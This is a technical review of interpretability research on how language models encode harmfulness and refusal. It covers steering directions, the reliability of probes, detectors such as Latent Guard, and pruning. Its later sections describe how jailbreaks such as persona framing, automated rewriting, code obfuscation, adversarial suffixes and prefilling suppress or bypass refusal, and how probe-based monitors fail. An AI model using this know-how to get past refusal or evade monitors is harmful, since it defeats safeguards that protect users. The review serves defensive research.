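One sentence in the team's forum post reverses the expected answers, as a reader there noticed, but they are correct in the slides and in the caption of the results figure.

The results for the harmfulness direction are the best evidence in the paper. Adding this direction to a normal request produces a refusal, while adding it to the cake question produces "Certainly". A direction that only made refusal words more probable couldn't do both. The simplest explanation is that the direction changes how the model represents the request, and the rest of the network then produces a response that fits the context.

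The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding it changes the answer to the bomb question from "Certainly" to "No". It seems much more likely that the direction promotes negative words whatever the question than that it makes the model consider bomb-making harmless. The answer to the cake question was already "No", so a push towards negative words would hide any change in how harmful the model took the cake to be. These results support the claim that the direction acts mainly on the wording of the answer, but they don't rule out that it also carries some information about harm.

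A reader of the forum post objected to this use of "refusal". In the steering experiment, a refusal was a reply with a stock phrase such as "Sorry". In the inversion test, it meant answering "No", even though that answers the question cooperatively. A model that was truly refusing would decline to answer, so the reader suggested that the refusal direction had failed to produce a true refusal, which might undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

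Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They said the "refusal direction" is named for its function, which is to elicit words with a refusing sense, and that the words vary with context. Its effect may be shallower than what the reader called "true refusal", and they thought it worth asking whether models represent declining to answer at all or have only learned to output certain tokens. Without the two prescribed answers, they said, the model might sometimes decline and sometimes say something similar to "No".

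The objection seems right about the word "refusal", but it doesn't undermine the main result, because the evidence that the harmfulness direction encodes harm comes from the "Certainly" answers, which don't depend on how one defines a refusal.

A bigger limitation is that the causal results don't carry over to every model. In the mixture-of-experts model, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass faded before the output. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found through interventions that refusal depends on harm in OLMo. The same appears to be true in GPT-OSS, but the evidence there is only correlational. In a third model, refusal tracked moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were inconclusive. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a direction for the decision to refuse or comply that is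 distinct from harm, but steering along it barely restored refusals. The separation of the two representations therefore replicates better than any one account of how they are connected.

### Jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues applied this to jailbreaks by giving each prompt two "belief" scores. The harmfulness score compares the model's hidden state at the request's last token with the two reference clusters, and the refusal score does the same at the template's last token. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests.

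For jailbreak prompts, the refusal scores were negative overall, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases, the model complied even though its hidden states still resembled those for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues limit this finding to "certain jailbreak methods".

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on encoded prompts, argues that if a model's representation of harm is intact, the fix is to change how the model uses it, and if the representation is degraded, the fix is more or better safety data. The team tried to tell the two cases apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

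Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which barely changed the models' harmfulness scores. This result comes from only a few models, and a later study of 138 models examines the effects of fine-tuning in more detail.

They turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if the model's hidden state at the request's last token falls in the harmful cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. They tested both on prompts that had jailbroken the models through adversarial suffixes (strings of characters optimised to defeat refusal), persuasion or prompt templates, and on plain requests on which the models had made mistakes.

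With Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of the harmful persuasion prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results against Llama Guard 3, but Zhao and colleagues describe its overall performance as comparable or better, depending on the jailbreak.

In this comparison, Qwen2's hidden states distinguished the prompts better than Llama Guard's output did. Both detectors work from the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that the text lacked the evidence.

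### Whether harmfulness is one direction

A single harmfulness direction may be an average of several different ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. They suggest this could help explain emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area may act on refusal signals that all areas share, and so weaken safety in all of them.

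Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found much less variation in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They fitted a linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They did most of the work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated some of it on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each probe used ten harmful prompts from its subcategory and ten harmless instructions, and took the attention step's output as input before it was added to the residual stream. Average test accuracy was 90%.

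To see how similar the 55 probes were, the team put their weight vectors into one matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that the vectors share. The effective rank $K$ is the smallest number of directions needed to account for a share $\tau$ of the vectors' total squared length:

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big)$$

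Here $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the vectors lies along the $k$-th direction. With $\tau = 0.95$, a single direction was enough at every layer of the Llama model except the second-to-last. If the vectors are about equally long, this means they lie around 13 degrees from a common line on average, so the probes for scams and weapons would be nearly identical.

The study's design may have made the subcategory directions look more alike than they are. The harmless examples for every subcategory came from the same ten instructions, so part of the common direction could be whatever distinguishes those ten from other text. The probes also transferred poorly, averaging only 65% accuracy when Shah and colleagues combined them and tested the result on HarmBench requests and grade-school maths problems. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 both ranked "Talal", "Halifax",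 "Fairfield" and "spokesman" among their highest-scoring words, though these have little to do with either kind of harm.

Shah and colleagues subtracted each probe's direction from the hidden states and fitted a new probe, which was again highly accurate. The information that separates the two lists therefore lies along at least two directions, and removing one does not erase it. The new probes were also similar to one another, though less so than the originals.

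The interventions fit this. Removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests only from 89% to 91%. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. But this result is hard to compare with Zhao and colleagues' steering. The sign of a direction found by singular value decomposition is arbitrary, so the published formula alone doesn't show whether the steering pushed towards harm or away from it.

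Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement about categories. Zhao and colleagues took differences of means at one token, while Shah and colleagues used probes that covered every token and shared a baseline. A general harmfulness direction with additional parts for each category would be consistent with both results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* adds that in GPT-OSS, about 82% of the direction lies outside the subspace that encodes broad moral categories, so it isn't simply a measure of moral content.

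### Producing harmful content

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, study a third ability besides recognising harm and refusing, which is writing the harmful answer. They argue that this ability depends on its own set of weights. They looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for other tasks, set them to zero, and measured which abilities suffered. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

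They began with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of each model and scored every weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less probable. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, for example, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The team took the weights with the most negative scores and spared any that were also important for ordinary instructions.

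The remaining set made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing it sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. One of these was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The pruned models went back to refusing even after such an opening. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer, which shows that pruning did more than increase refusals.

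The models kept most of their other abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, including questions about financial advice. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen weights did not have the same effect on harmful answers.

The same weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Pruning weights found from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The separation appeared mainly in aligned models. When refusal was disabled in a series of OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, the separation remained only in those from the preference optimisation stage onwards. Refusal training therefore seems to change how a model produces harmful content as well as whether it refuses.

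Orgad and colleagues then compared four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. The most important weights for each ability were largely different. Pruning the weights for producing harmful content left the other three abilities mostly intact, and pruning the weights for refusal left the ability to produce harmful content intact. A model could therefore write harmful content while still recognising it as harmful.

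This supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, but with a different measure of detection. Orgad and colleagues asked the models to judge requests and scored their written answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the harmfulness signal at any particular token. The pruned models also tended to refuse the questions about harm, so the team had to prefill the start of an answer to find out that the models could still detect it.

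The pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights collapses. They are also not responsible for emergent misalignment, since removing them before fine-tuning did not reduce it. The knowledge behind the harmful answers largely survives the pruning. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples mostly restored their harmful answers, although some of these looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

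## Do probes detect harm or only wording?

A probe could do well in many of these experiments without detecting harm. If it had learned only the typical phrasing of a harmful-request dataset, it would separate that dataset from ordinary instructions almost perfectly. It would also keep working after fine-tuning, because researchers give the fine-tuned model the same requests. That result would show only that the model still represents phrasing, which we would expect anyway.

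In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious requests mostly detect wording rather than harm. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust probes' high accuracy on data similar to their training data, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs.

### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues tested seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the hidden state of the last token after the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. When they combined a harmful dataset with a harmless one and tested on 20% of those requests, the classifier was more than 98% accurate.

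They then fitted probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. They describe the losses as 15 to 99 percentage points. Each of the three contains only one kind of request, so "accuracy" means the share of harmless Dolly requests that the probe passed, or the share of harmful requests that it flagged. The losses were 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets. For the two Llama models, the probes flagged these shares:

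| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca very well but classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless.

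Using more training datasets helps, but not reliably. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes). On Llama-3.1-8B, probes had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately fitted probes, whose scales may differ. Results also varied widely by dataset, with the Llama probes flagging 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench.

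Fomin also fitted a classifier on the same hidden states to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered the harm probes' accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The information about source and harm therefore seems to overlap.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) checks whether its probes detect harm or only wording by applying them to two harmless datasets. The early-layer probe separated these datasets with an AUROC of 0.87, but separated harmful from harmless requests in the same benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.64. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless requests better, at 0.93, but it also separated the two harmless datasets at 0.79.

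The difference between sources can be trivial. In the copies that Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction did, so punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

### Harmless rewrites and trigger words

Wang and colleagues next tested how well requests could be classified by their words alone. They used naive Bayes, which estimates how typical each word or short phrase is of harmful and harmless requests and combines the estimates. On familiar datasets its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% in most combinations. This shows that wording is enough to solve the task, but not that the probes use it, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, especially on an easy test.

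A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original data, but their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37% on the rewrites. Since the rewritten requests were harmless, this means the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

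GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, and accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. With Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, for example, the probe flagged 79% of the rewrites as harmful but only 4% of the paraphrases.

These results are strong evidence that the probes respond to phrasing, but weaker evidence that they respond only to phrasing. During training, every request phrased like AdvBench was harmful, so training did not require the probe to separate harmful from harmless requests within that style. The results don't include a test on paraphrases of the original harmful requests. If the probe still flagged those, it would be detecting something besides the phrasing. If it classified them as harmless, Wang and colleagues' case would be much stronger.

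The rewriting may have added some noise. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sounded or looked similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some rewrites may therefore be odd enough to differ from ordinary harmless requests in ways unrelated to grammar.

In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, which contains prompts with alarming words in innocent contexts, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful. The researchers conclude that probes learn "instructional patterns" and "trigger words".

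### Threshold shift or missing information

Poor accuracy on new data has at least three possible causes. The threshold may be in the wrong place, the probe's weights may reflect the wrong difference between the training lists, or the hidden states may lack the information altogether.

Wang and colleagues' own results count against the last of these as a general explanation. When they asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the problem is that the probes fail to use that understanding. But asking the question might make a model compute something it otherwise wouldn't, so this doesn't prove that the information is in the model's hidden states when it is given the request alone.

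Their published figures also allow a rough test of whether a shifted threshold explains the loss in accuracy. The BeaverTailsEval probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 14.0% of Dolly and 41.7% of AdvBench. If the scores for both datasets are normally distributed with equal spread, these rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.87 and an AUROC of about 0.73. The best possible threshold would then classify 67% of an equal mix of the two datasets correctly, compared with 64% at the original threshold, so very little of the loss in this case seems to come from the threshold.

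The ForbiddenQuestions probes did even worse. In six of the seven models, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench requests than of harmless Dolly requests. Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix this, because the probes seem to rank requests by something other than harm.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their choice of layer was responsible. For probes fitted on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, the results in three models were:

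| Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | Share of AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94–98% | 23–33% |
| Middle | 99.6–99.9% | 32–46% |
| Last | 99.5–99.6% | 34–43% |

Classifiers reading the first layer already score 94% to 98% on the familiar test, which shows how easy it is, since a model has done very little processing by then. The middle layers did no better than the last one overall. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network didn't help much either. On one Gemma model, all of these classifiers were only about 23% to 30% accurate on the harmless rewrites. But every check used the last token and a fixed threshold, and every classifier learned from the same kind of confounded data.

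Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states and found the harmful requests and their harmless rewrites in the same cluster. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The difference between harmful and harmless requests need not lie along any of those directions. In the models Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was about 82 degrees from the direction in which harmless requests varied most, so a plot of the main variation could easily miss it.

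### Matched requests

A better test uses harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words, so those words can't be used to tell them apart. XSTest provides such prompts if one also uses its harmful half, which includes requests such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on most of the prompt types and tested them on the rest, keeping harmless prompts in the same split as their harmful counterparts. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

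The harmful half of XSTest matters because its harmless prompts are fairly easy to separate from a different harmful dataset. Using small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, and got AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.979 when separating two unseen harmful datasets from harmless XSTest prompts. A text classifier also does well on a similar test, which weakens these results as evidence against Wang and colleagues.

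Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared probes with a word-count classifier, using an adapted version of Llorente-Saguer's method. The probes separated new AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. The word-count classifier scored 0.976.

Schwarz then used 450 pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, of which one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. Such a pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed all of them by hand. On the main set of 70 pairs, the results of the same classifiers fell sharply:

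| Classifier, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca | AdvBench against harmless XSTest | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means probes, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.57 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.54 |

The probes lost much of their apparent ability, but they still performed much better than the text classifiers, which were close to chance. The hidden states therefore contain information relevant to harm beyond the vocabulary of the training data.

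This experiment also gives the best estimate of how many of the probes' errors come from a wrong threshold. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of their harmless partners, so they got 37% to 50% of all requests wrong. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the error rate fell to between 23% and 33%. The wrong threshold thus accounted for roughly a third to a half of the errors, and the rest came from overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests.

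Some of that overlap is due to topic. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a monitor has to apply the same threshold to every topic, and a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful one about a less alarming topic.

The type of failure depended on how Schwarz fitted the probe. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, fitted on the same 200 requests, flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners at their original thresholds, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. On harmless XSTest prompts, the difference-of-means probes flagged at most 1.2% and the other probes flagged none, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. False-alarm rates like these depend on the particular probe, its training data and its threshold, so they can't be read as properties of the model.

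When Schwarz trained on matched pairs instead, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995 on unseen pairs, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Text classifiers also recovered when trained on matched pairs, to an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96, and a direct comparison on the 70 pairs found no clear advantage for the hidden states. The probes may therefore be detecting wording rather than harm, since even carefully matched requests may differ in wording that a classifier can learn.

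Better training data could also help, even if it contains no matched pairs. Schwarz fitted another difference-of-means probe, corrected for the ordinary variation in hidden states, on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories. It reached 0.95 to 0.97 on the 70 pairs. The method changed along with the data, so the wider range of requests may not fully explain the result.

### Requests that only look harmful

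Probes trained on XSTest are worse at distinguishing harmful requests from alarming but harmless ones in another dataset. Tsatsos tested them on OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 prompts that were written to sound harmful but that automated moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's advantage over the text classifier was only 0.03, which is within the uncertainty.

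The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless look-alikes but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Thresholds transferred badly here too. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench.

Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on seven aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted probes on their usual four datasets, then tested them on 354 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, after removing near-duplicates of requests they had already used. They compared these with 300 ordinary requests and 300 of the harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench. AUROC was almost perfect on the original datasets but fell to 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against the look-alikes.

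The probes rank unseen harmful requests above unseen harmless ones, which partly answers Wang and colleagues, because a probe that had learned only the style of AdvBench would have trouble doing this. But Cao and colleagues concede that part of the near-perfect separation on their own requests comes from the sources of those requests, and the same caution applies to their fine-tuned models.

At the thresholds fitted on their original data, the two token positions gave very different results:

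| Probe position | Unseen harmful requests flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Template's last token | 97–99% | 47–83% |

Cao and colleagues infer from this that the template's last token reflects the model's tendency to refuse, since aligned models often refuse these look-alikes. They think the request's last token stays closer to what the request asks for. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless requests that a model refuses cluster with harmful ones only at the template's last token.

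The flag rates alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the probe at the request's last token flags fewer harmful requests and fewer look-alikes, as it would if its threshold were stricter. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the ranges in the table correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.95 at either position, so the two probes might separate the two kinds of request about equally well. Fomin saw a similar pattern on HarmBench, where moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the end of the template raised the share flagged from 43% to 65%.

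The token position an operator chooses for a probe changes which mistakes are common. A probe at the request's last token rarely flags harmless questions that sound alarming, but at its original threshold it misses half to three quarters of unseen harmful requests, even when they are undisguised.

### What a study has to control for

The evidence so far suggests that probes detect something between wording and harm, in proportions that depend heavily on the training data. To support the claim that a model "still knows" a request is harmful, a study should take several precautions:

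- Test on whole datasets that the probe has never seen, and check whether the probe also separates two harmless datasets. If it does, some of its score on harmful requests probably comes from their source.
- Match the requests for length and remove formatting differences such as final punctuation.
- Put the same trigger words in harmful and harmless requests, and report results for both. A probe that flags nothing would have a perfect record on harmless XSTest prompts.
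- Use matched pairs that share a topic and a form, and keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test data. The study should also compare scores across pairs, because a monitor never sees a request next to its harmless partner.
- Fit a word-count classifier on the same training data and give it the same tests, including the unseen datasets. The bag-of-words result of Lee and colleagues shows how high that baseline can be.
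- Report AUROC or $d'$ as well as the share flagged at a threshold fixed in advance. Without both, readers can't tell a misplaced threshold from a loss of separation.

Steering experiments, like probes, provide evidence that the signal is more than wording. In Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer while the request stayed the same. So at least in the models they tested, the direction reflects more than a dataset's style.

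## What jailbreak prompts do to the harmfulness signal

There are two main accounts of why jailbreak prompts work. In the suppression account, the prompt makes the model represent the request as harmless, so nothing triggers a refusal. This should lower the harmfulness signal at the request's last token. In the bypass account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but this no longer leads to a refusal. The harmfulness signal should then stay high at that token, while the refusal signal falls at the template's last token. A harmfulness probe on the request could therefore detect a bypass but would probably miss suppression.

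### Evidence for suppression

The main evidence for suppression comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) were fairly easy to jailbreak. The other three were more strongly aligned Llama models.

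For each type of jailbreak that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in the hidden state when the jailbreak is added to a request:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big(h\big(\text{jailbreak}_j(x)\big) - h(x)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of 282 requests, and $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. If different jailbreaks work the same way, their vectors should be similar, and subtracting one type's vector should stop the other types from working.

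The jailbreak vectors were fairly similar to one another, with mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four easily jailbroken models. As controls, Ball and colleagues used a vector for translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and an unrelated vector for happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

A cosine of about 0.5 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because all the jailbreak vectors start from the same point, the average plain request. If this average and the averages for two types of jailbreak were all equally far apart, the two vectors would form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the jailbreaks had nothing in common. The Italian vector starts from the same point too, but translation may move the hidden states less, which would also lower its cosine with the others.

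The steering results are better evidence. Ball and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had worked, usually 20 of each type, and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the hidden state of every token. They repeated this with the harmfulness direction removed from the jailbreak vector, and with a random vector. The table shows how many of the prompts still worked in five of the models:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
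|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The vectors worked across very different types of jailbreak, including suffixes of meaningless characters. Some of the effect may come from general disruption of the models, especially Qwen. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 16 points, while the other models' scores fell by at most 5.

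To measure suppression directly, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In Vicuna 13B, the hidden states moved sharply towards this direction near the end of a plain harmful request. With every type of jailbreak they tested, the hidden states at the end of the instruction were less aligned with this direction. The other models showed similar drops, except MPT 7B, where the drop was much smaller. The jailbreak vectors also lost much of their effect without the harmfulness direction, again except in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that suppression is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

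### Problems with the suppression account

Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness signal and how often it works, though one would expect a relationship if suppression explained why jailbreaks succeed. Distracting the model with other tasks and asking for a poem lowered the signal most, but the poems worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. One persona attack seemed to lower it only a little in Qwen and worked more than 96% of the time.

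The jailbreak vectors remained almost as similar to one another after Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from them, so most of their similarity comes from something else. That could be another mechanism or just their shared starting point.

A more basic problem is that the harmfulness direction may partly measure refusal. Ball and colleagues validated it by showing that models refused harmless requests when it was added, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction has this effect. Because hidden states at the end of the instruction might reflect the decision to refuse, Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over the whole instruction. The drops were then smaller in every model except MPT 7B. A successful jailbreak has to prevent refusal, so part of the original drop may reflect reduced refusal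 rather than reduced recognition of harm.

### Role-play leaves the signal at the request

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put both harmful and harmless requests in the same fictional framings to separate the effect of the framing from that of the harmful request (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*). They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They tested four role-play framings on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Role-play cut the average refusal rate to at most about 10%, from between 41% and 99% depending on the model and the set of requests.

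Let $r$ be the average difference between the harmful and harmless hidden states without the framing, and $\delta$ the same difference with it. Chowdhury and colleagues measure how much of the original difference survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. They computed $\rho$ for the tokens of the request and again for the template tokens just before the answer. In the late layers of three models, they found:

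| | Request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play stopped the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

When role-play jailbreaks worked, about three quarters of the difference remained at the request but only about a tenth remained just before the answer, as the bypass account predicts.

The comparison has two limitations. The first measurement averages over the words of the request, which appear unchanged inside the framing, so one would expect much of the difference to survive in that measurement. The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked a system message that the plain requests had. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, at 0.80 and 0.11.

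Chowdhury and colleagues also restored the lost difference by adding it to the hidden states just before the answer. In the best settings this brought back refusal for every request, but they had computed the correction from those same requests. On held-out requests, a related edit that counteracted the fictional scenario reduced harmful answers in all four models. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The hidden states at this position therefore influence refusal, but these edits don't make refusal more selective for harmful requests.

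Other studies, including Zhao and colleagues' work on "belief" scores, also find that the harmfulness signal survives jailbreak prompts. *JBShield* (2025) decodes the relevant directions into words and reports that jailbreak prompts activate words similar to those for plain harmful requests, such as "caution" and "warning". It attributes compliance to a separate "jailbreak concept" that overrides the harmfulness signal. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier study in which the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that this earlier study covered only two types of jailbreak and one model.

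### Three attacks with three patterns

Chua and colleagues compared three classes of attack using the same measurements. Persona framing asks the model to play a character. Automated rewriting uses another language model to rephrase the request until it works. Code obfuscation hides the request in a programming task. At layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the successful attacks gave these results:

| Attack class | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
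|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | High |
| Automated rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | Active | High |
| Code obfuscation | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

Persona framing fits the bypass account, as the role-play results do. Automated rewriting and code obfuscation fit suppression, but both results have other possible explanations. Automated rewriting changes the request itself, often into something that looks educational, so the new text may really be less harmful than the original. Code obfuscation changes the format completely, and Chua and colleagues compared it with plain requests rather than harmless requests in the same kind of code, so the weaker signal may come from the format.

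The refusal signal under automated rewriting is also puzzling. If the refusal direction controls refusal and is active, the model should refuse, but these prompts succeeded. The signal may have been too weak, or the rewriting may have moved the hidden states along this direction for some unrelated reason, but neither explanation is adequate as it stands.

The patterns are less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts using code obfuscation again looked like harmless requests. But Chua and colleagues report moderate to high values on both signals for persona framing and automated rewriting in one analysis, and a negative harmfulness signal for automated rewriting in another. The three separate patterns are therefore well supported only in Llama.

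#### The angle between harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues attribute these patterns to the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama, this angle is smallest around layer 12 and largest between layers 20 and 28. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, an attack can lower one signal without lowering the other.

In Qwen, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, or angles of 80 to 87 degrees. It rises modestly in the middle layers and sharply at the end. The two signals could therefore be separated at most depths in Qwen.

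Two perpendicular directions make such attacks possible but don't show that the attacks work this way, because later layers can still link the directions. If they do, an attack would have to interfere with that link, which the angle between the directions doesn't measure.

#### The signal returns during the answer

Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer. They contrasted harmful answers with harmless ones to get a harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful answers to get a refusal direction. Answers produced by persona framing and automated rewriting had strong signals along both directions, even though the rewritten prompts had looked harmless. Answers produced by code obfuscation had a weaker signal, but it was still distinguishable from that of harmless answers.

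By then, the model is processing its own harmful text as well as the prompt, so it may be responding to new evidence and may not have recognised the request from the start. A monitor could still use the later signal to catch an attack that it missed at the prompt. How well this would work is uncertain, because Chua and colleagues plotted each class at the token where its signal peaked, and a monitor that reads a fixed token would often pick up a weaker signal.

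During the answer, the angle between harmfulness and refusal also differs by model:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
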